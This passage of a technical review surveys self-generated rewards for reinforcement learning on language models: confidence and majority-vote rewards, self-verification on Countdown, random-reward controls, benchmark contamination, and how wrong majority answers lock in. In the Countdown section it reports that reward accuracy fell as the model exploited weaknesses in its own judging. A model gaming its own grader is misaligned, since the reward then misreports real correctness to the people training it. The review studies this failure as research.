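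In the researchers' data, correct solutions settled on their answer earlier and fluctuated less. The simplest reward would be the average of consistency minus volatility over all solutions with the same answer, but a few outliers could distort it. CoVo instead represents each solution as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and uses the length of the average arrow:

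r = (1/G) · ‖ Σ_i Con_i · (cos Vol_i, sin Vol_i) ‖

G is the number of solutions that share the answer. If all the solutions have the same volatility, the arrows point the same way and the reward depends only on consistency. The reward therefore penalises differences in volatility within the group, but not volatility that is uniformly high. CoVo also adds a bonus for improbable reasoning steps, to keep the solutions varied. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo, compared with 51.8% with GRPO on true answers.

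A second model can also provide the labels. *Co-RL* (2026) trains two models on each other's majority answers and analyses a simplified case in which they learn at the same rate. In this case, a model trained on its own votes reaches the correct answer only if it starts with a probability above 1/2 of giving it. If the models train on each other's votes, both reach the correct answer as long as their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. With 0.7 and 0.4, the weaker model therefore reaches an answer it would have missed alone. But with 0.6 and 0.3 the pair fails, although the stronger model would have succeeded alone.

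### One formula for confidence and agreement

*No Free Lunch* (2025) observes that the various confidence measures all gauge how close the model's output distribution is to putting everything on one option. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* extends this idea to agreement, and writes most of these rewards in a single form:

r = ψ( σ · average of H(q, π) ), where H(q, π) = −Σ q log π

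H is the cross-entropy between a reference distribution q and the model's distribution π. The sign σ is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function. Self-certainty uses the uniform distribution as q and a positive sign, so it rises as the model's distribution moves away from uniform. Token-level entropy sets q equal to π and uses a negative sign. For sequence probability, q puts all its probability on the token the model sampled.

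For EMPO, π is a distribution over whole answers instead of tokens, and q puts all its probability on the answer the rollout gave. If ψ is the exponential function, the reward becomes the probability of that answer, which EMPO estimates from the share of rollouts in the group that gave it. Majority voting is the extreme case, in which π is sharpened until the leading answer has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. Confidence and agreement therefore both measure how concentrated the model's outputs are, but neither independently checks whether the favoured output is right.

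### The model as its own judge

A model can also grade its own work. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model to write several responses to each instruction and then score them out of five against criteria listed in a prompt. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to each instruction over the lowest-scoring one. Because the same model wrote and graded the responses, this training could change how it graded as well as how it wrote.

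The training ran in offline rounds. The model wrote and graded a batch, and the researchers used the results to train a new version, which produced the next batch. Niu and colleagues distinguish such pipelines from test-time improvement because the system in use doesn't benefit until the separate training has finished.

Later methods use the model's verdicts as rewards in online reinforcement learning, where each update uses newly graded outputs. *RLSR* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) did this for arithmetic puzzles, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used self-verification results as rewards for mathematical reasoning. Both rely on tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

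*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, for example, a player might have to try many combinations before finding 25 + 3 × 7. Checking that expression only requires doing one multiplication and one addition, and confirming that it uses the given numbers.

The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Each model proposed an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. That true-or-false judgment was the reward. Other runs based the reward on the output's average log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence, or on a program that calculated the correct result. Both models did much better with their own judgments than with the confidence reward.

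Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting weaknesses in its own judging. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. Staying above 0.5 is not demanding, since random verdicts would agree with the truth half the time. The recovery is more informative, because long training with the study's other self-generated rewards ended in collapse.

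The result also depended on the wording of the judging prompt. One version, adapted from *RLSR*, listed four conditions and asked for "True" if all of them held. The other told the model to act as a strict verifier, reject empty or malformed expressions immediately, and not try to solve the problem itself. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only with the strict prompt, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both. The tuned model started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and finished above 80%. Self-judgement therefore needs a model that can follow the judging instructions, and a user without answer keys would find it hard to tell in advance which prompt will work.

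The study classes self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers. It argues that such checkers stay equally reliable as a model's outputs become more sophisticated. That is true of a program that does the arithmetic, but in the Countdown runs the model did the checking, and its reliability changed during training. The reward is still self-generated, because the information comes from the model. It differs from confidence because it uses a different ability, checking an answer, and on Countdown the model checked well enough for the reward to help.

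### When the world supplies part of the reward

TTT-Discover replaces the model's verdict with a measurement. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which introduced the method, applies reinforcement learning to a single difficult problem while the model is trying to solve it. The model reasons and writes code, a program runs the code, and the result determines the reward:

| Problem | Reward |
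|---|---|
| Making a low-level program (a kernel) run faster | 1 / running time |
| Designing an algorithm for a programming contest | Test score |
| Analysing measurements of single cells | 1 / mean squared error |

A new kernel that runs in half the time earns twice the reward, even if the model had low confidence in it and it was unlike the model's other attempts. A vote or a confidence score would have penalised it. The method is also designed to find one excellent solution rather than achieve a high average, and the model need not remain good at anything else. The method set new records on almost every problem the researchers attempted, using only an open model.

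Retraining the model that solves the task takes many rollouts, which *HarnessTTT* (2026) puts at 25,600 per problem, in 50 rounds of 512. *HarnessTTT* instead trains a separate proposer to improve the harness, meaning the prompts and code around the solver. This makes the reward harder to interpret, because a good score can come from a better harness or from a lucky sample by the solver. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) also avoids retraining the large model that writes solutions. It updates only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and still takes its reward from a program that runs and scores each candidate.

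A model can also get a score from outside without running an experiment. LADDER, a method for learning integration, tests a proposed antiderivative numerically at sample points, which is far easier than deriving it. RPT has the model predict the next token in ordinary text and checks the prediction against the actual token. Both methods can mark an answer wrong even if the model gives it every time.

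SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), is a mixed case, because the model writes the training data but doesn't score it. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes study material, such as question-and-answer pairs, and a program updates the model's weights on it. The updated model is then tested. In the outer loop, the test score becomes the reward for the study material, so the model learns to write material that raises the score. Each reward requires a separate round of training, which takes much more compute than counting votes.

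The test determines how much outside information SEAL receives. If people supplied the questions and answers, the reward contains their knowledge. If the model generated them from the passage, only the passage comes from outside, and a misreading could end up in both the study material and the test.

The table lists the main methods by where the information in their rewards comes from.

| Method | Reward | Source of information | Kind of task |
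|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Self-certainty | Token probabilities | Mathematics, code |
| RENT, EM-RL | Negative entropy | Token probabilities | Mathematics, science, code |
| RLSC (Li and colleagues) | Probability of the whole output | Token probabilities | Mathematics |
| TTRL | Match with the majority answer | Agreement among samples | Short answers |
| EMPO | Share of samples with the same meaning | Agreement among samples, plus a clustering rule or model | Mathematics, free-form questions |
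| Co-rewarding | Match with the majority answer to a rephrased question | Agreement across two wordings | Mathematics |
| CoVo | How steadily the reasoning favours its own answer | Token probabilities and other sampled answers | Mathematics, science, general knowledge |
| Self-verification | True-or-false verdict | The model's judgement | Puzzles that are easy to check |
| SEAL | Test score after training on self-written data | A source text and a test | Learning from new text |
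| TTT-Discover | Measured performance of a solution | A program that runs and scores it | Single scientific or engineering problems |

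## Why can training on wrong votes still help?

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 using its own majority votes, its score roughly tripled, even though the votes were right on only 37% of the questions at the start. This is surprising because a majority vote returns the answer the model already prefers, so training on a wrong answer should make the model worse.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The rewards may be much more accurate than the votes they come from. The errors on different questions may cancel out when the system combines them into one update. Or most of the improvement may come from things a model can learn from almost any reward, such as how to present an answer.

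### Lucky hits

A wrong vote can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the true answer is 12, the majority answer is 15 and one rollout's answer is 20. The rollout doesn't match 15, so it gets a reward of 0, the same reward it would get if it were scored against the true answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

When the vote is wrong, only two groups of rollouts get the wrong reward. Those that match the pseudo-label get 1 instead of 0, and those that give the true answer get 0 instead of 1. On such a question:

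reward accuracy = 1 − share of rollouts with the pseudo-label − share with the true answer

Reward accuracy therefore depends on how scattered the wrong answers are. Here are two ways that 16 rollouts could produce a wrong vote:

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that wins the vote | 3 | 12 |
| True answer | 1 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers, all different | 12 | 3 |
| Rollouts with the correct reward | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |

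On AIME 2024, the untrained model's answers were scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of its outputs. Reward accuracy was 92% when label accuracy was 37%, so the pseudo-label and the true answer together must have made up only about 13% of rollouts on the questions with wrong votes. Label accuracy rarely rose above 50% during training, but reward accuracy stayed above 75%. Zuo and colleagues point out that, oddly, a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes and they differ more.

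But a reward accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model initially got about 13% of its answers right. A program that gave every rollout a 0 would have been accurate about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

Reward accuracy also counts every rollout equally, but GRPO doesn't. In the scattered example, each of the three rollouts with the winning answer gets an advantage of +2.08, and each of the other 13 gets −0.48. Although 75% of the rewards are correct, 54% of the total absolute advantage goes in the wrong direction, and the update reinforces only a wrong answer. Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong vote, but they don't explain how the right answer could overtake the winner.

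Correct rewards also become rarer when wrong answers cluster, for example when many rollouts make the same natural mistake. Multiple-choice questions force some clustering. If 16 rollouts split 7, 5, 2 and 2 over four options, and the true answer is the one with 5 votes, only 4 of the 16 rewards are correct. As training makes more rollouts converge on a wrong pseudo-label, fewer are left to get a correct reward of 0.

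### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues argue for studying the update from a whole batch of questions rather than the vote on each one, because every question in the batch changes the same weights. In their measurements, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question in any one update. The overall effect of wrong votes depends on whether those on different questions push the weights in the same direction.

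To measure this, they split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E

G_true is the update that the true answers would have produced. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction by which the vote shortens the step in that direction, and the misdirection, E, is the part of the vote's update at right angles to G_true. If the true answers would move the weights 10 units north and the vote moves them 8 units north and 3 east, the shrinkage is 0.2 and the misdirection is 3 units. The cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, is 0.94.

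Shrinkage does little harm, since it acts like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is more serious, but it can cancel out across questions. Suppose each question pushes the weights 1 unit in a shared, useful direction and 5 units in its own random direction. With 25 questions, the useful pushes total 25 units, and the random ones total about 25 because they partly cancel. With 2,500 questions, the totals are 2,500 and about 250. The useful total grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the total from unrelated errors grows only with its square root.

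The general result is:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

R is the size of the misdirection relative to the true update, B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of those questions with wrong votes. s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true gradients. ρ_e is the coherence of the errors, meaning their average alignment between one question and another, and ρ_g is the same measure for the true gradients. If ρ_e is 0, the errors are incoherent and R shrinks towards 0 as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong. If the errors are coherent, a larger batch cannot bring R below about ε(s_e / s_g)√(ρ_e / ρ_g).

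Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring the same outputs both by vote and against the true answers. Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two true-answer updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. After correcting for this sampling noise, they estimated the cosine between the vote's expected update and the true one at 0.997 to 1.013, where values above 1 are possible only because these are estimates. On the main model, errors from wrong votes were no more coherent than the gradients from a random reward. In that model's first training batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the true answer on an estimated 82% of them.

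They then added errors deliberately. In one version, they flipped a share of the true rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct outputs and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated cosine with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
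| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If the flip rate is ε, the average reward becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) times the true reward. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so at a 30% flip rate the expected update is 40% of its original size. The length rule's errors are of the same kind on every question, and at a 30% error rate the update points slightly away from the true one.

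Confidence rewards have a milder version of this problem, because they are higher for confident outputs on every question. Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.90 on this model, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote.

The flipping experiment measured only the direction of a single update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, including full training runs, and also concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study used a model's own wrong answers as the labels for all its training questions, and the model finished 9 points lower on MATH-500. Those errors resemble a wrong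 majority vote more closely than random flips do.

### Where cancellation falls short

Wilson and colleagues stress that the updates match only one step at a time, so two training runs can still end in different places. In their Qwen3-4B-Base comparison, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes, and to 84.5% with training on true answers. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap. They also found that errors from successive steps share a small common direction, so they build up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

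The cosine also excludes questions on which every rollout is wrong, which are some of the most worrying, because the true answers then produce no update to compare with. On the main model, only 164 of 256 questions had both right and wrong rollouts and could be included.

Cancellation also needs many different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 questions. AIME 2024 has only 30, and TTRL trained on them 80 times. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. Cancellation therefore explains results from a large, varied training set better than it explains TTRL's best-known result.

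### Training almost entirely on wrong votes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested a more extreme case. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and selected 32 questions on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on those questions with majority-vote rewards. The majority vote was right on one or two questions in a few early steps, and on none after step 100. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and a set of AMC problems still rose.

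Lucky hits can't explain much of this. More than 40% of rollouts agreed on the wrong answer, so fewer than 60% of the rewards could be correct at the start, and that share fell as agreement increased. The batch also had almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. Under Wilson and colleagues' account, training could still help if the wrong votes rewarded something that the true answers would also have rewarded. An obvious candidate is finishing the solution and stating an answer clearly, which helps on any question.

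In a second experiment, the same researchers trained the model on one question at a time, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. They chose six MATH-500 questions on which the model's most confident output was usually wrong and made 100 passes over each. The model went from wrong to right on two other questions. Errors couldn't cancel across a batch, because each batch contained only one question.

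The choice of test questions makes this less surprising. In an earlier experiment, training directly on either of the two questions had also corrected the model's answer to it, because the model's most confident output was usually right even though its default answer was wrong. Training on a different question may have made the model more likely to give its most confident answer. This is evidence that sharpening can carry over from one question to another, but not that the model learned new mathematics from its mistakes.

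Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary votes and large batches. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 training steps on other problems, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the correct majority answers became wrong.

### Gains from random rewards

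The third explanation is that many of these gains don't depend on correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of math problems with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training. One reward was a coin toss. Another went only to rollouts that matched a particular wrong answer obtained by majority vote.

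| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| True answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote, taken once before training | 27.1 |
| Known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training on the majority vote gained 27 points, only 3 more than training on labels that were always wrong. A researcher who had tested only the vote might have credited the whole gain to the vote's accuracy.

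Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to this model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. It did so in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it. Training on any of the flawed rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. Even without training, forcing each solution to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

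Coin-toss rewards can also favour some habits, even though they reward and penalise every kind of output equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far an update can raise a token's probability. With a typical cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise only to 60% before the cap applies. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which is above any possible probability, so the cap never restrains it. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. In runs without clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably.

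The same rewards helped other models much less. Rewarding answers known to be wrong, or rewarding answers at random, usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models and often made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL itself on ten models and found large gains for Qwen but often none for the others.

Zuo and colleagues responded by testing more models. TTRL raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct from 42.3% to 52.4%. It also raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. The two groups used different training settings, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, random rewards rarely help these models, so gains of this size suggest that the vote itself contributes to the improvement.

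### Questions the model had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that almost any reward works on Qwen because the model had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
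|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The first three are the mathematics benchmarks on which Zuo and colleagues reported TTRL's largest gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when shown only 60% of each question's text. Training could improve its score on such questions by making it state a memorised answer in the right form.

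To remove this possibility, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct results improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards and rewards for majority answers known to be wrong gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding every incorrect result made performance collapse. They concluded that contamination was the main reason for the earlier gains. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Many have long decimal answers, such as 8586.00036544592, which the model almost never gets exactly right. Random rewards may have failed partly because the model had no reliable method for them to reinforce.

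Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, support the same conclusion. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Formatting also explains part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they wrapped each question in the model's official chat template. Much of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and those from official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

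These findings also weaken some of the evidence for cancellation. Wilson and colleagues counted their 13 corrected majorities on MATH-500 with a Qwen3 model, and Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 series. Some of the corrections may therefore be memorised answers that became easier to retrieve. Memorisation is less of a concern for the cosine measurements, because they compare two rewards on the same outputs and include two Llama models.

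### Random rewards on clean problems

Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They also disputed the role of clipping. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's outputs less varied but provides no useful signal about which outputs are better, and less variety doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

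Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea with two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One came from the end of its general pretraining, the other from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on higher-quality, more task-focused data. The researchers trained both versions on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. With rollouts written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With rollouts written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it can't explain why the later version gained more, and something the model had already learned must also matter.

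In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised the score of a later version of the model on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so the training must have made existing skills easier to use.

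The largest gains from random rewards depend on luck. One run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16 runs, which gained 4.5 points on average. Someone without the correct answers couldn't tell which run to keep. Random rewards are therefore more useful as a control than as a training method, because they show how much a model can improve when its rewards contain no information about correctness.

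For TTRL, the size of this effect depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained similar amounts on MATH-500 from votes, wrong answers and random rewards, which suggests that most of its improvement didn't depend on accurate votes. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, which could complete few of the questions that Wu and colleagues tested but still gained 15 points on MATH-500 with TTRL. Better formatting could account for some of that increase. A direct test would be to train the same model on newly written problems with votes, random rewards and format rewards, and compare the results. Wu and colleagues ran similar experiments on clean arithmetic, but they didn't include an ordinary majority vote, which is right on some questions and wrong on others.

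## How does a model lock in its own errors?

Lock-in occurs when majority-vote training strengthens the most common answer to a question, right or wrong, until nearly every sample agrees and the question stops contributing to training. A model can improve on a benchmark overall while becoming more likely to repeat its wrong answers to particular questions.

### How quickly the leading answer takes over

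*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* works out the speed of this process from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which weighs reward against change:

maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before the update, and β is the price of moving away from it.

At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. Such a shift gains the difference between the two outputs' rewards and costs β times the difference between their values of log(π / π_ref), so at the optimum the two must balance. Outputs with the majority answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. For the majority outputs, log(π / π_ref) must therefore be higher by 1/β. In other words, a full update multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) relative to everything else. If p is the total probability of the majority answer,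 its odds grow by that factor:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, so the factor is about 2.72. A wrong answer has 40% of the probability, the true answer has 35%, and a third answer has the remaining 25%. The wrong answer's odds start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. One full update raises them to 1.81, which is a probability of 64%. Further updates, each starting from the model that the last one produced, give:

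| | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| True answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Third answer | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

The true answer began only five points behind, but it receives no reward for being close. It shrinks by the same proportion as the third answer, so the ratio between them stays at 7 to 5. If the true answer had started at 40% instead, it would have risen to 97% in the same four steps. Concentrating probability on an answer the model already preferred is called sharpening.

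A lower β makes sharpening faster. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and one full update would take the wrong answer from 40% to above 99.9%. In the table, the penalty measures each change from the most recent model. If it measured change from the original model instead, then with β at 1 the wrong answer would stop at 64%, because that is the best trade-off between reward and change.

### The assumption that does the work

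The study proves that if these updates continue, the majority answer's probability converges to 1. The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update covers at least a minimum share of the distance to the full-update optimum.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. If one answer wins every vote and each win strengthens it by more than a vanishing amount, it must end up with all the probability. The second assumption mainly affects how long this takes. The theorem therefore describes what happens once one answer wins every vote, but it doesn't show which answer that will be.

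When two answers are close in probability, either can win the vote. If the wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the true one 35%, the true answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of samples of eight, and ties with it in another 16%. Even in samples of 64, the true answer gets more votes than the wrong one about 30% of the time. An update after such a vote would favour the true answer over the wrong one, or occasionally the third answer over both.

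The researchers defend the assumption by pointing out that a large enough sample will nearly always return the model's most probable answer, and that each update then strengthens it. They tested this on four MATH-500 problems, training on one problem at a time for 50 steps. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. But they drew 1,024 rollouts at every step to reduce the randomness of the vote, which makes a narrow lead much less likely to be overturned. TTRL uses 64 rollouts for its vote, and many of the study's own runs used eight. Training on one problem at a time also meant that no other question could affect the result.

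Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. If s is the share of the distance that an update covers, and p* is the probability after a full update, then:

p_new = p + s · (p* − p)

Partial updates slow sharpening but don't change its end point, as long as the same answer remains the most common. When β is 1 and the majority answer's share is close to 100%, a full update closes about 63% of the remaining gap to 100%, while a partial update with s = 0.1 closes about 6%. On one of the four problems, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39% at the tenth and 91% at the twentieth.

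### Twenty-five questions trained alone

The same researchers studied how a model's own reward affects its answer to a single question. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, with 100 passes over each problem and eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a rollout, so the experiment tested confidence rather than voting. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer was correct during training.

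Training changed whether the model's answer was correct on only 3 of 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing answer, whether right or wrong.

Two of the three changes corrected wrong answers, on the same two problems that improved when the model trained on other problems. The model's most confident output on each was usually correct, but greedy decoding, which chooses one token at a time, did not produce it. Training made the greedy answer match the confident one, so even these corrections amplified a preference the model already had.

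On the third problem, the model went from answering correctly to answering incorrectly. Its highest-reward rollout kept alternating between correct and incorrect, so the reward reinforced correct answers at some steps and incorrect ones at others. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the highest-reward rollout is stable.

### A race that ends early

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated what happens in undecided cases under majority voting. They used multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each letter then has one score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The gap between two letters is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

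An update raises the logit of the letter that wins the vote and lowers the others in proportion to the votes they received. Suppose A beats B and C by 4 votes to 3 and 1. In the simplest version of the calculation, A's logit rises by 0.25 times the step size, while B's and C's fall by 0.19 and 0.06 times the step size. If B wins the next vote by the same margin, the gap between A's and B's logits returns to its original value.

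At first the gap wanders like this, because two nearly equal letters win about equally often. Once one letter has pulled ahead by chance, it wins more of the votes, and each win increases its advantage. Sampling noise in the first few updates therefore decides the winner, and later updates mostly enlarge the lead. The lock-in law gives the probability that the answer in second place at the start will win:

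P(runner-up wins) ≈ P( Y > g / (σ̄ · √η) )

Y is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and g is the gap at the start. The effective step size, η, is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly the gap responds to a change in the weights. The constant σ̄ measures the accumulated noise of the votes:

σ̄² = ∫ v(t) · e^(−2I(t)) dt

Here v(t) is the noise that voting adds at time t, and I(t) is the total growth rate of the gap up to then. The exponential term gives later noise less weight, because a lucky vote at the start is magnified by all the growth that follows, while the same vote later adds little to a lead that has already grown. Hwang and colleagues prove the law for letters with separate logits, in the limit of small steps.

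The main illustration uses a question with ten options, two of them close leaders, with eight samples per vote and η = 0.02. The runner-up wins 30% of the time, as the law predicts. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical run locked in.

In the earlier contest between a wrong answer at 40% and the true answer at 35%, the gap is log(40/35), or 0.134. Hwang and colleagues computed a noise constant of 0.46 for a case of this shape with eight votes. Under the law, the true answer would win about 18% of the time with η at 0.1, but only about 2% with η at 0.02, because many small steps average out the luck of individual votes. The sharpening theorem gives the true answer no chance, so its assumption of a stable majority is a fair approximation only for small steps.

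### What shared weights change

In a real network the letters don't have separate logits. They depend on the same weights, so pushing down one letter also moves the others. As a question sharpens, the letters behind the two leaders lose probability, and whichever leader is more closely tied to them is dragged down too. The law then needs an extra term:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P( Y > (g + B) / (σ̄ · √η) )

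B is the accumulated effect of this drag on the gap, and σ̄ now includes the noise that arrives through the shared weights. A negative B helps the runner-up. In one illustrative case with a third answer at 20%, the first answer has to start with about 42%, against 38% for the second, to have an even chance. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not B, so a low learning rate makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't guarantee that the initial leader will win.

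To test this, the researchers trained small sets of add-on weights for three Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions for each model. Before training, they measured how shared weights linked the answer letters and simulated the race between the letters on each question. These forecasts predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, while forecasts that ignored the shared weights did badly. The forecasts that included the shared weights were better at ranking questions than at giving exact probabilities, and they were too confident for some models and too cautious for another.

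When Qwen2.5-1.5B started with a wrong answer in the lead and the correct one second, the correct answer won 19% of the runs with four votes per update, 15% with eight or sixteen, and 12% with 32. Using more votes per update made the initial error harder to escape because the vote more reliably picked the leading answer.

They also trained sets of up to 64 questions together. In sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when the same questions were trained alone. But a change of leader didn't necessarily correct an error. Training on questions that had settled early kept shifting answers to the others towards the same winning letters, and the winners within a set agreed more often than in separate runs.

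In the experiment, none of the 1,792 answers that locked in was later overtaken. The researchers counted an answer as locked in when one letter reached 95%. They kept training 14 sets of 64 questions for 300 steps, once with each of two optimisers. At 95%, another letter would draw level in a vote of eight at most about once in 2,700 votes, so the reward almost never goes to a different letter. Updates from the other questions could still have changed a locked-in answer, but they didn't.

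These results come from small models that answered with a single letter and were trained without clipping or a penalty for drift. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach the same answer in many ways, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for such models.

### The extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that write full solutions. They ran TTRL with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks and followed each question through training.

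Many questions that the model ended up answering wrong had started with a competitive correct answer. Among the MATH-500 questions that the Llama model lost or never mastered, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the early period when the correct answer can still win. This window covered roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems. Questions that had lost their correct answer rarely recovered it.

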